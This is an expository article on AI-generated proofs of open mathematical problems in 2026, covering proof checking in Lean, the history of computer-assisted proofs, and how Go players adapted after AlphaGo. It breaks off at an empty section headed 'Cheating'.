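# AI proofs of open mathematical problems, the response of mathematicians, and the comparison with Go after AlphaGo

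## What a proof is for, and how a computer checks one

In 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems began to settle mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades or longer. These included the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, and the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, Srivastava (2026) counted several hundred other difficult problems that AI solved within two or three months, and reported that students in an algebra class had started asking whether they had a future in mathematics. Professional players of the board game Go faced a similar question ten years earlier, when the program AlphaGo beat one of the strongest of them, and people often bring up the comparison when they argue about the future of mathematics.

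The AI systems produced proofs. A proof is a chain of reasoning that leads from axioms (basic assumptions) and results already proved to a new statement, which is then called a theorem. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians propose or believe but have not proved. An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has yet answered with a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem says that for any whole number n greater than 2, no three positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Despite its name, it was a conjecture for more than 350 years, and it became a theorem in 1994 with a proof of over a hundred pages.

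Examples alone cannot prove a statement about infinitely many cases, but a single counterexample disproves it. Someone who looks at 3, 5 and 7 might conjecture that every odd number above 1 is prime. The next odd number, 9, is a counterexample.

### The two jobs of a proof

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add one, dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 has a prime divisor, so every finite list must be missing at least one prime.

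The argument makes the result certain for every list anyone could write down. It also lets a reader see why the result holds: adding one leaves a remainder in every division. Miller, in *Communicating and trusting proofs*, distinguishes a proof that explains the "why" behind a theorem from a proof that serves as a certificate, which a reader can check for correct form and then trust. Srivastava makes the same distinction between knowing that something is true and knowing why.

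Most proofs that people write do some of both, so the difference seldom mattered in practice. Srivastava separates the two with a thought experiment about Fermat's Last Theorem. Number theorists value the 1994 proof mainly for what it showed about modularity, a deep correspondence between certain curves and certain highly symmetric functions, which now organises much of their subject. If a machine had produced a valid but impenetrable proof in 1990, mathematicians would have known that the theorem was true but would still have had to discover everything that made the proof important. Two good proofs of one theorem can also draw on different ideas and point towards different further results. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, gives the example of Pythagoras's theorem, which one author may prove by cutting up areas and another by comparing similar triangles.

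Scholars disagree about how much weight each job deserves. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to serve its purpose in mathematics, and that generating correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to the subject. They point to failed proofs that taught mathematicians a great deal. They also cite the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who in 1999 imagined an oracle that could tell whether any mathematical statement was true. Rav thought it would be a disaster, because mathematicians invent their concepts and methods while they search for proofs. The philosopher Jeremy Avigad, whom Weatherall and Wolfson discuss at length, sees less of a conflict. In his view, a proof justifies belief in its theorem because a formal version exists, and it can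 also aid understanding. The dispute is about what else mathematicians should want from a proof, and how much they should want it. It does not affect whether a correctly proved theorem is true.

### How a written proof gains acceptance

Someone who has a proof writes it up and usually posts it online as a preprint, which no journal has yet reviewed. The author then submits it to a journal, where an editor sends it to one or more referees, specialists who report on it. According to *Accepted proofs* (2023), referees usually begin by judging whether the claim is true, new and interesting enough for that journal. They may also ask for explanations or large changes. Meanwhile, the author gives talks, other specialists look for holes, and some of them start using the result. The topologist William Thurston recalled in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that, as a student, he learned partly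 through seminars and conversation which theorems people accepted.

Correctness is often the smaller part of the discussion with referees. Lehalle recalls that nobody questioned the proofs in two of his own papers. The main issue with one was whether to split it into two papers, and with the other whether to write the argument in the language of probability or of differential equations.

Mathematicians share a standard for what counts as a proof. Klowden and Tao (2026) explain in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that anyone who doubts an argument can, in principle, insist on more detail until each step is a plain application of the axioms and rules of logic. In 2011 Edward Nelson claimed that the usual axioms of arithmetic contradict one another, which would have been a catastrophe for mathematics if true. The dispute ended when a critic pointed out a subtle flaw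 and Nelson agreed.

In practice, referees do not always check every line, and papers in some fields now routinely run past a hundred pages. Klowden and Tao say that experienced readers rely on the "smell" of an argument, meaning whether it has a clear strategy, where the hard part lies, and whether it resembles methods that have worked before. Such readers are usually right, but errors survive. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, discovered years after publication that a key step in one of his important papers was wrong. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) attributes the late discovery to the habit of not checking a trusted author's hard technical arguments.

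So publication in a journal does not determine whether mathematicians accept a proof. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous question about three-dimensional shapes, appeared only on a preprint server, as *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) notes, and mathematicians accepted it after checking it themselves. In 2021, a journal published Shinichi Mochizuki's long argument for the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of numbers related by a + b = c. The journal belongs to Mochizuki's own institute and he is its chief editor, though a special committee made the decision without him. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, mathematicians in general have still not accepted the proof.

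### How credit follows

Credit goes to whoever first makes a complete proof public, normally judged by the date of the preprint. The paper lists the people who found the argument. In most of pure mathematics their names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who did what. Universities consider papers, and letters from specialists who have read them, when they hire and promote mathematicians.

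Prizes take longer to award. The best known are the seven Millennium Prizes of one million dollars each, which the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offers for problems that include the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. Under its rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022), a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians worldwide must have generally accepted the solution, which the institute alone decides. The institute takes no direct submissions, so a solver cannot ask it to check a proof. Perelman qualified for one of the prizes but declined the money.

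The whole arrangement assumes that proofs arrive slowly enough for specialists to read them, and that whoever signs a proof can explain it.

### A small proof in Lean

A formal proof is written in a programming language, in enough detail for software to check every step. Its connection with ordinary proofs rests on what philosophers call the Standard View, which holds that somebody can turn any correct written proof into a formal one with enough work. Weatherall and Wolfson set out this view in order to criticise it. The work is called formalization, and in March 2026 Klowden and Tao estimated that it takes five to ten times as much effort as writing the original proof.

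Most recent AI proofs use Lean, a language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. Lean is not itself an AI system, as Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, is careful to tell beginners. A user imports the definitions and theorems that the work will need, writes the statement, writes a proof, and has Lean check it. Here is a complete example, adapted from lecture notes by Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*:

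```
theorem swap_parts (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The theorem is that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. For instance, if 12 is even and greater than 10, then it is greater than 10 and even.

The word `theorem` marks the start of a theorem, and `swap_parts` is its name, which later proofs can use to cite it. The first bracket introduces p and q as propositions, meaning statements that may be true or false. The second bracket gives the assumption, with h standing for a proof of `p ∧ q`, where ∧ means "and". The claim, `q ∧ p`, comes after the colon that follows the brackets. The proof starts at `:= by`.

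At that point Lean displays one goal, `q ∧ p`. The instruction `constructor` splits it into two smaller goals, first q and then p. The line `exact h.right` closes the first by supplying the right-hand half of the assumption, which is a proof of q. The last line closes the second with the left-hand half. No goals remain, so the proof is finished. Swapping the last two lines would supply a proof of p where the goal is q, and Lean would report an error.

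Instructions such as `constructor` and `exact` are tactics, small programs that build the final proof, an object called a proof term. In this case the term is `And.intro h.right h.left`, a pair with its two halves exchanged. In Lean every proposition is a type, just as "whole number" is a type of data in other programming languages, and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. For example, a proof that p implies q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the type its author gave it, which is mechanical.

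### Mathlib and the kernel

Unlike the example above, which is self-contained, a theorem about prime numbers or curved spaces needs definitions of those objects and hundreds of earlier results. Lean users take these from Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers started in 2017. By Rothgang's figures, in August 2026 it held about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions from about 770 contributors. It had 60 reviewers, 28 of whom could accept new material. Much of advanced mathematics is still missing, and Subramanian observes that a missing piece of background can take more work to formalize than the theorem that needs it.

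Lean's kernel receives the finished proof term and accepts or rejects it. The main version is about 8,000 lines of code, small enough for specialists to examine closely, and programmers have written independent checkers in other languages to compare against it. Mistakes elsewhere in Lean should do no harm. If a faulty tactic builds a bad proof term, the kernel should reject it.

A proof that Lean accepts can still rest on false assumptions. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), a beginner's guide to Lean, illustrates this with the statement 2 = 3. Lean rejects an attempt to prove it by the usual method for equalities, but if a user declares it as an axiom, Lean will accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 6. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal so that a user can fill the gap later. Neither is hard to detect, because one command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends.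 According to the Lean reference manual, users should look for any axioms beyond three standard ones.

It is harder to ensure that the formal statement expresses what its author meant, because the kernel only checks the proof against that statement. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) warns that a proof assistant will certify a correct proof of a subtly different theorem. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and an author who forgets this can state something other than the intended claim. A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition behind it. This is still much less work than checking a full proof, since even Fermat's Last Theorem takes only a couple of lines to state in Lean. For AI-written proofs, the Lean manual recommends stricter tests than the everyday check.

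### Language models and the checker

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Given a request, it writes a reply piece by piece, and the reply can be an essay, a mathematical argument or Lean code.

Klowden and Tao note that AI-written arguments can look flawless and still contain glaring errors, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime. This undermines the "smell" that referees rely on, because a language model's writing often lacks the signs that usually give away a weak human author.

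Lean supplies the missing test. The model receives a formal statement and writes a candidate proof, which Lean checks. If a step fails, Lean returns an error message, often with the goal that remained open. The model uses that message to try again, until the kernel accepts a proof or the operators stop the run. Developers can also use the results in training, by rewarding the model for proofs that pass. Subramanian explains that the search can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable, because confidence in the result comes from the small checker at the end. A rejection doesn't show that the theorem is false, since the statement may be true and the attempted proof bad.

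The same tools have reduced the work of formalization. In *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, a September 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves. He also wrote that the company Anthropic had formalized all of Fermat's Last Theorem the week before and "hardly caused a stir". Rothgang had listed that project as unfinished in August.

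The cycle produces a certificate, which may be a very poor explanation. Lehalle complains that a Lean script gives no sense of purpose and mixes the main ideas with routine steps, so that a human reader cannot yet tell them apart. Fortnow noticed that mathematicians and companies had also begun to use Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before anyone had written an account that people could follow.

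## Computer-assisted proofs and the first disputes, 1976 to 2017

Long before language models could write proofs, mathematicians were arguing about proofs that show a theorem is true without explaining why. In July 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof of the four colour theorem that relied on about 1,200 hours of computer time. Many of their colleagues were unsure whether to call it a proof.

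### The four colour theorem

The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. The later proofs still build on Kempe's strategy.

Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, explains how to prove that four colours are enough for every map. The proof needs an unavoidable list of small groups of countries, called configurations, which means that every map contains at least one of them. Each configuration must also be reducible, which means that any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to the configuration, if necessary after some swaps of colours. Now suppose that four colours are not enough for some map, and take such a map with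 the fewest countries. It must contain a configuration from the list. Without that configuration the map is smaller, so four colours are enough for what is left, and reducibility then gives a four-colouring of the whole map, which contradicts the assumption.

Kempe's list consisted of single countries with two, three, four or five neighbours, and his argument failed for five. Mathematicians repaired it by replacing the five-sided country with larger configurations. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a cluster of four five-sided countries is reducible. Six countries form a ring around the cluster, and there are 31 essentially different ways to colour that ring. Sixteen extend to the cluster directly, and colour swaps turn the other fifteen into colourings that do. A person can check this in an afternoon, but a ring of fourteen countries has 199,291 essentially different colourings.

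Heinrich Heesch invented a method called discharging to prove that a list is unavoidable. Each country with k sides gets a charge of 6 − k. The charges always add up to 12 on maps where exactly three countries meet at each corner, the only maps that matter here. Fixed rules then move charge between nearby countries, which leaves the total unchanged. If a map with none of the listed configurations would end up with no positive charge anywhere, its total could not be 12, so no such map exists.

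Heesch expected about ten thousand configurations, and an early estimate put the checking at up to 50,000 hours of computer time. Haken proposed working mainly on the list and changing the discharging rules whenever a configuration was hard to prove reducible. Appel and Haken used 487 rules, which they applied by hand to about 10,000 neighbourhoods, while the computer tested some 2,000 configurations for reducibility. If the computer couldn't settle one within a set limit of at most ninety minutes, they replaced it with others. They estimated that checking the output for one of the harder configurations by hand would take someone about five years of forty-hour weeks.

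The *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* published the proof in December 1977, seventeen months after the announcement, with the list cut from 1,936 configurations to 1,482. One of the referees, Frank Allaire, had been close to finishing a proof of his own. Other mathematicians took much longer to persuade. When Haken lectured in Toronto in August 1976, the audience applauded politely, and one mathematician after another worried about an undetected error in the printouts. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because the proof did not explain why a suitable list should exist.

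In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko gave the best-known version of the objection. He argued that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end. Nobody had gone through the reducibility checks, and nobody could, so mathematicians were accepting a key step much as a physicist accepts the result of an experiment. Ted Swart, who had worked on the problem, answered this sort of worry by pointing out that people make slips and, unlike computers, get tired. Secco and Pereira (2017) review the philosophical dispute and think that Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments dissolves some of the supposed problems.

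Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas, who eventually did most to settle the matter, were more worried about the part of the proof done by people than the part done by computer. In the early 1990s they tried to check the published proof and gave up after a week. No one had independently checked the entire discharging argument. They spent a year on a new proof along the same lines, with 633 configurations and 32 rules, and used a computer for both halves. Anyone could rerun it at home in a few hours. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), mathematicians immediately accepted this version, published in 1997, even though it relied more on the computer than the earlier proof had.

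A gap remained because, as Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* (2008), running a program again on the same input cannot reveal a programmer's mistake. In 2000 he used the proof assistant Coq to verify part of the 1990s program, then realized that his formal description of what the program should do might itself be wrong. The only way to rule out such errors was to formalize the entire theorem, which he finished in 2005, in about 60,000 lines. He first proved that whenever the checking program returns "true" for a configuration, that configuration is reducible. Coq could then settle a configuration with 20 million cases by running the program. The work also produced some new mathematics about how to describe maps, and Gonthier came to think that formalization forces people to understand why a proof works.

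It did not produce the explanation that Stewart wanted. In *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), Thomas wrote that the result was still "not yet fully understood", a year after the simplified proof he had helped write. Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) gave another proof, with 2,822 configurations, all of the type that is easiest to check. The March 2026 proof that Quanta Magazine describes uses 8,202 configurations and gives a much faster way to colour maps, taking about n log n steps for n countries where the 1997 method took n². Carsten Thomassen, who co-wrote it, still wants a proof without a computer.

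Wilson tells of a head of department in the 1970s who would not let Appel and Haken meet the graduate students. He reasoned that no first-rate mathematician would now work on the problem, since he could no longer be the first to solve it, and that a decent proof might therefore never be found. These later proofs show that good mathematicians did keep working on it, although nobody has yet found the proof he was hoping for.

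### The Robbins conjecture

Appel and Haken devised their argument themselves and used a computer to check the cases. In 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, found a proof on its own.

The problem concerned Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y", and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that all the laws of Boolean algebra follow from three assumptions. The order of terms in a sum doesn't matter, nor does their grouping, and

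n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Herbert Robbins conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the last one:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

This is true in ordinary logic, because the left-hand side holds exactly when "x or y" and "x or not y" both hold, which happens exactly when x does. The hard part was deriving Huntington's equation from it. Robbins and Huntington tried and failed, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later studied the problem.

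According to McCune's *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (1996), S. Winker had proved by hand in the early 1980s, guided by searches with earlier programs, that finding two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C) would be enough to prove the conjecture. EQP started from the assumption that no such elements existed and combined equations until it reached a contradiction. The difficulty was the number of combinations. Hurd, in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*, gives the example of matching x + x + x against y + z + u + v, which has 1,044,569 possibilities when order and grouping are free. A shortcut in EQP kept 139 of them, at the risk of missing a proof. EQP found the proof on 10 October 1996, after about eight days, using about 30 megabytes of memory.

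McCune posted the result that month, and a journal published it the next year. He wrote that proofs found by programs "are always questionable", so he used a second program, Otter, to write out a fully detailed proof with EQP's as a guide. A third, very simple program then checked each step. EQP's proof was only about fifteen steps long, so a determined reader could also work through it.

The steps were still dense. Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, had to invent a new notation to make the proof something people could follow, and argued that such a change can make an area accessible to people when only computers had been able to work in it. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, every proof known as of 2000 still derived from EQP's. Hurd calls EQP's proof the first checkable one that a computer had found for a theorem that had defeated mathematicians. It probably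 helped that little else depended on the answer. In *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times*, McCune lists a few theoretical applications and says he knew of no practical ones.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. That arrangement fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 percent. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998.

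*The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) explains that the proof first divides space into cells, so that the question involves only one ball and its near neighbours. The arrangement of neighbours gives a graph, a pattern of points joined by lines. A computer lists every graph that could come from a counterexample, then rules out each one by showing that the distances and angles it requires contradict each other.

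*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the last step with a simple example. Suppose a packing required a number x with x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. If y stands for x², then y is at least 4 and x + y is at least 6. But x + y cannot exceed 3, so no such packing exists. Replacing nonlinear terms in this way leaves linear inequalities, which computers handle quickly.

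The proof also requires nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities. The computer checks these with interval arithmetic, which keeps guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each quantity despite rounding errors. For example, when x is between 1 and 2, a crude calculation for x − arctan x gives bounds of −0.11 and 1.22, which do not settle whether the quantity is positive. A better method gives bounds of 0.108 and 0.927, which prove that it is.

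The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Hales's proof, and they worked for years until they were exhausted and quit. The subject had a history of false claims, one of which Hales had refuted a few years earlier, so nobody was inclined to accept the proof without careful checking. The full proof did not appear until 2006, nearly eight years after submission, and the referees had still not been able to certify every step. According to one account of the review, which Hales and colleagues quote, the referees had found the claims they checked in detail to be essentially correct and were strongly convinced that the approach was sound.

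In January 2003 Hales had meanwhile announced Flyspeck, a project to get around them by producing a formal proof, and an international team completed it in 2014. The proof took an estimated 20 work-years and came to about half a million lines, most of them for HOL Light, a proof assistant with a kernel of only a few hundred lines. Computers verified more than 23,000 inequalities (the original ones, cut into pieces), a list of 18,762 graphs and 43,078 linear problems. The inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours, compared with about ten for an ordinary program without the formal checking. A second group repeated the calculation at Radboud University in the Netherlands and got identical results.

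The team corrected hundreds of small errors. They also found one serious error in the original argument, which *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) repaired, and a bug in one of the original programs that had not affected the answer. Because they had rewritten the proof to make it easier to formalize, Hales and colleagues do not claim that the 1998 version was free of errors. They acknowledge that the weakest point is a statement someone had to copy by hand into HOL Light from Isabelle, a different proof assistant used for part of the work. A journal published the official account in 2017, nineteen years after the announcement. By then others could run the check again, so it no longer mattered much whether twelve referees could certify the proof.

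### Jaffe and Quinn against Thurston

The computer proofs troubled people because they had more detail than anyone could read. In 1993 and 1994 mathematicians argued about the opposite problem, mathematical claims made without proofs. Physicists working on string theory had begun to produce striking claims of this kind, and some mathematicians were following their example.

Jaffe and Quinn, in *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), accepted that speculation was useful but wanted to keep it apart from proof, much as physics separates theorists from experimenters. They wanted authors without a complete argument to write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and a major share of the credit to go to whoever supplied the argument. Their main fear was what they called a dead area, where someone has claimed full credit for a result but left the proof unfinished, so nobody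 else has much reason to finish it. Jaffe had experienced something similar. In 1973 two respected Russian mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced a result that he and his colleagues were working on. His colleagues resumed work only two years later, when no proof had appeared, and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos later retracted their announcement.

Jaffe and Quinn also named William Thurston. They wrote that his theorem on the geometry of certain three-dimensional spaces had become a roadblock because he never fully published the proof. Thurston replied in his essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* that specialists had quickly accepted the theorem and were using it, and that published sources now documented it. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) remarks that people who quote the essay often forget that it was a reply to Jaffe and Quinn.

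Thurston's larger objection was to the idea that mathematicians exist to produce theorems. He thought the better question was how they "advance human understanding of mathematics". He noted that people new to computers sometimes print out the first 10,000 primes, then discover that they didn't want a list. He saw the four colour controversy in the same way, as a desire for understanding that had little to do with doubt about the theorem. That fits Stewart's complaint very well, but it fits less well with the questions in Toronto about hidden errors, or with the statement by Robertson's team that some doubt about the proof's validity remained.

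Thurston's most striking evidence came from his own career. As a graduate student he began studying foliations, ways of filling a space with layers like the pages of a book. He quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems, including an exact condition for when a space has a foliation. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), this work won him the American Mathematical Society's Veblen Prize in 1976. But within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field and advising one another not to enter it, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and he soon moved on too.

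He did not believe that the interesting questions had run out, and he gave two other reasons. First, his papers recorded conclusions in a formidable style and left out the background that outsiders needed, so the proofs were hard to learn. Second, his colleagues wanted to understand things for themselves, whereas he had assumed they wanted answers. They also needed theorems of their own to prove, because the profession rewards theorems.

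When Thurston turned to three-dimensional spaces, he sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, concentrated on explaining how he thought, and was slow to publish proofs of everything he knew. Other people found their own proofs, and the subject flourished. This is his own recollection of two fields that also differed in other ways, and it includes no count of who left or why. It still counts against Jaffe and Quinn's view that missing proofs were to blame for dead areas, because Thurston had published at least his most important theorems on foliations in respectable papers, and people left that field anyway. Both sides agreed that researchers avoid a subject when someone else seems to have taken all the credit.

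Jaffe and Quinn wrote in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that most of the reaction they had received from mathematicians was very favourable. One contributor to *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* objected that the discipline they wanted to create already existed under the name "applied mathematics".

### Standards for computer proofs

The Kepler case led the *Annals* to adopt a policy on computer-assisted proofs. Its editors conceded that referees might not check the computer part line by line, and said they would instead examine how authors had guarded against error. Hales and Ferguson had already taken one precaution that such a policy encourages, writing the same algorithms separately in two programming languages and comparing the results.

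Hales and colleagues recommend auditing formal proofs, and most of the audit needs no specialist in the subject. The auditor checks the axioms and the formal statement, as with a Lean proof, but also reruns the proof and inspects the proof assistant for tricks, in case the authors meant to deceive. Flyspeck's formal statement is that, for balls of radius 1, the number of centres inside a sphere of radius r is at most πr³/√18 + cr², for some constant c. This amounts to Kepler's claim because cr² becomes negligible beside r³ as the sphere grows.

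In 1994 Thurston called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being, although he expected useful software before many years passed. Flyspeck showed that such proofs were feasible, but it took 20 work-years to formalize a single theorem, so no journal could ask for a formal proof with an ordinary paper.

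## How professional Go players adjusted to stronger programs, 2016 to 2026

While mathematicians were still spending years formally proving a single theorem, professional Go players had to get used to programs that could beat any of them.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives extra points, usually 6.5 or 7.5, called komi. Players often have more than two hundred legal moves to choose from, and it is hard to tell who is ahead because a group that looks safe may be captured forty moves later. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that Go would be harder for computers than chess because its principles are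 "more qualitative and mysterious". Fifty years later, the best programs still played at the level of good amateurs.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo from two neural networks and a search algorithm. A neural network is a program with a very large number of values that are adjusted by training on examples. AlphaGo's policy network estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each legal move. DeepMind trained it first on records of human games and then by having AlphaGo play against itself. The value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position.

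The search combined the two. It repeatedly followed a line of plausible moves to a position it had not yet examined, took an estimate of the winning chances there, and averaged that estimate into the score of every move along the line. At each step it followed the move with the largest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average estimate, P is its probability from the policy network, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.5 and 80 tries, so it scores about 0.61. Move B has a lower average, 0.50, and a probability of 0.1, but it scores about 0.67 because it has had only 5 tries, so the search tries B next. If B turns out badly, its average drops and the search returns to A. After many thousands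 of rounds, AlphaGo played the move with the most tries.

### The matches of 2016 and 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a Korean player who had won more world titles than almost anyone. In *8 years later*, Lee recalled that he had expected to win easily and had thought the match was a casual experiment.

AlphaGo won the first game. In the second, it placed its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge. Players had learned that such a move gives the opponent too much territory along the side, and commentators at first thought it was a mistake. The policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand, but the search rated it highly, and AlphaGo won again. Hassabis (2026), who runs DeepMind, still presents "Move 37" in *From games to biology and beyond* as the moment that showed the methods were ready for scientific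 problems.

Lee lost the third game too. In the fourth, he wedged a stone into the middle of AlphaGo's position at move 78. The program misjudged the resulting fight for several moves and eventually resigned. AlphaGo won the fifth game and took the match 4–1.

Many players still hoped that someone stronger could win. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0. Ke, a 19-year-old from China, had led the world rankings for two years. The World of Chinese's *the alpha and omega of go* (2017) describes a week of "emotional strife" for Ke and the fans. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in 2026 for *go lives*, thinks Ke could not possibly have won a game.

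Later that year DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* explains how programs of this type train. The program plays many games against a copy of itself. The policy network learns to match the moves the search favours, and the value network learns to predict the winner. Better networks make the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the networks better examples. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

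### Free engines

DeepMind retired AlphaGo and never released it, but other programmers rebuilt it from the published method. Volunteers started Leela Zero in late 2017. Facebook released its own engine, ELF OpenGo, and reported that it had won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals (Facebook AI, 2019). KataGo, which David Wu first released in 2019, became the usual choice for study. Anyone can download it, and people donate computer time to train it.

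Players liked KataGo partly because it estimates the score in points as well as the chance of winning. The chance of winning can be a misleading measure of a mistake. The Go player tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, reports that on an empty board a home computer gives White a 60 percent chance of winning with a komi of 7.5 and 44 percent with 6.5. A one-point mistake can therefore sharply lower a player's chance of winning early in an even game but barely change it when the player is already losing badly, even though the loss in points is the same.

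### What changed in study and play

A player can now load a finished game into an engine and get a graph of the winning chances after each move. Sharp drops mark the likely mistakes, and the player can try other moves at those points to see how the estimates change. Morse starts with a guess, for instance that a different move would be half a point better. KataGo doesn't explain its estimates, so if it rates that move three points worse, he tries to work out why and then tests a new theory.

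Before 2016 he would have had to ask stronger players and trust their answers, and he would probably have had to go to Asia to find enough of them. Even Korea has a limited number of top professionals to ask. Fanatical Futurist (2026) credits wider access to training with helping more women climb the rankings.

The most visible change was in the opening. Players learn joseki, standard corner sequences that are supposed to give both sides a fair result. Teachers used to warn students against invading a corner at the 3-3 point (three lines from each edge) early in the game, because the invader gains a little territory while the opponent builds a strong wall facing the centre. AlphaGo's later versions invaded there within the first few moves, and professionals soon did the same. They also lost interest in some old joseki, such as the Large Avalanche, a long and dangerous sequence that a professional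 once had to know in full before starting it.

Morse says that learning when to abandon a pattern proved more useful than copying the engines' new patterns, which is what people had expected to do. An engine may stop halfway through a corner sequence and play elsewhere because a move on the far side of the board has become more urgent. Players who understand this can mix several standard sequences so that the opponent's usual replies no longer fit together. In his view, top professionals now memorise fewer long sequences and more general principles than before, although a few very long sequences remain, such as the "flying knife".

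According to Fanatical Futurist, players train to reproduce an engine's moves as closely as they can, even when they do not understand them, and some think this has drained the game of creativity. Tuesdaybornwhale makes at most ten real decisions before move 60 of a typical tournament game, plays the rest of the opening from memory, and constantly fights the temptation to stop thinking when studying with an engine. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo of Korea, the world's top player, chooses the engine's move more than 37 percent of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence of copying, since strong players often agree on the best move. Morse has also heard Shin point out moves in his own games where he thinks KataGo's recommendation is wrong.

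Weaker players can suffer in another way. Morse, who took up the game after Lee's match, learned by guessing what had gone wrong and trying something else next time. He now meets beginners who are sure a move is correct because KataGo chose it, and who get frustrated because they treat the game as an answer sheet. Studies of professional games reach different conclusions about how much the programs have improved play.

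### Lee Sedol's retirement

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019 at 36. He told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there would still be an opponent he could not defeat. He later said that he had learned Go as an art and could no longer enjoy it once machines played it better. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean players' association over deductions from his prize money, so AI may not have been the only reason he retired.

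His public remarks since then have been more cheerful, although he often makes them at events about AI. At one run by an AI company in March 2026, he spoke of "an era of collaboration". Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* reports that he also said AI teaching could make the game easier to take up. *"I Too Lost My Job to AI"* (Yeon, 2026) reports that in August he said he had lost his job to AI, but told people not to panic.

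The Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol Marks Ten Years Since the AlphaGo Match* (2026) quotes Lee as saying in July that AI had widened the gap between players, because the best ones make the best use of it. This is compatible with the gains for women and for players outside Asia, since an engine can give many more people a good teacher and still help the top players most. Jang's *New "Human Moves" After AlphaGo* (2026) reports that by September Lee was comparing the difference between himself and Shin to that between heaven and earth.

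### Cheating

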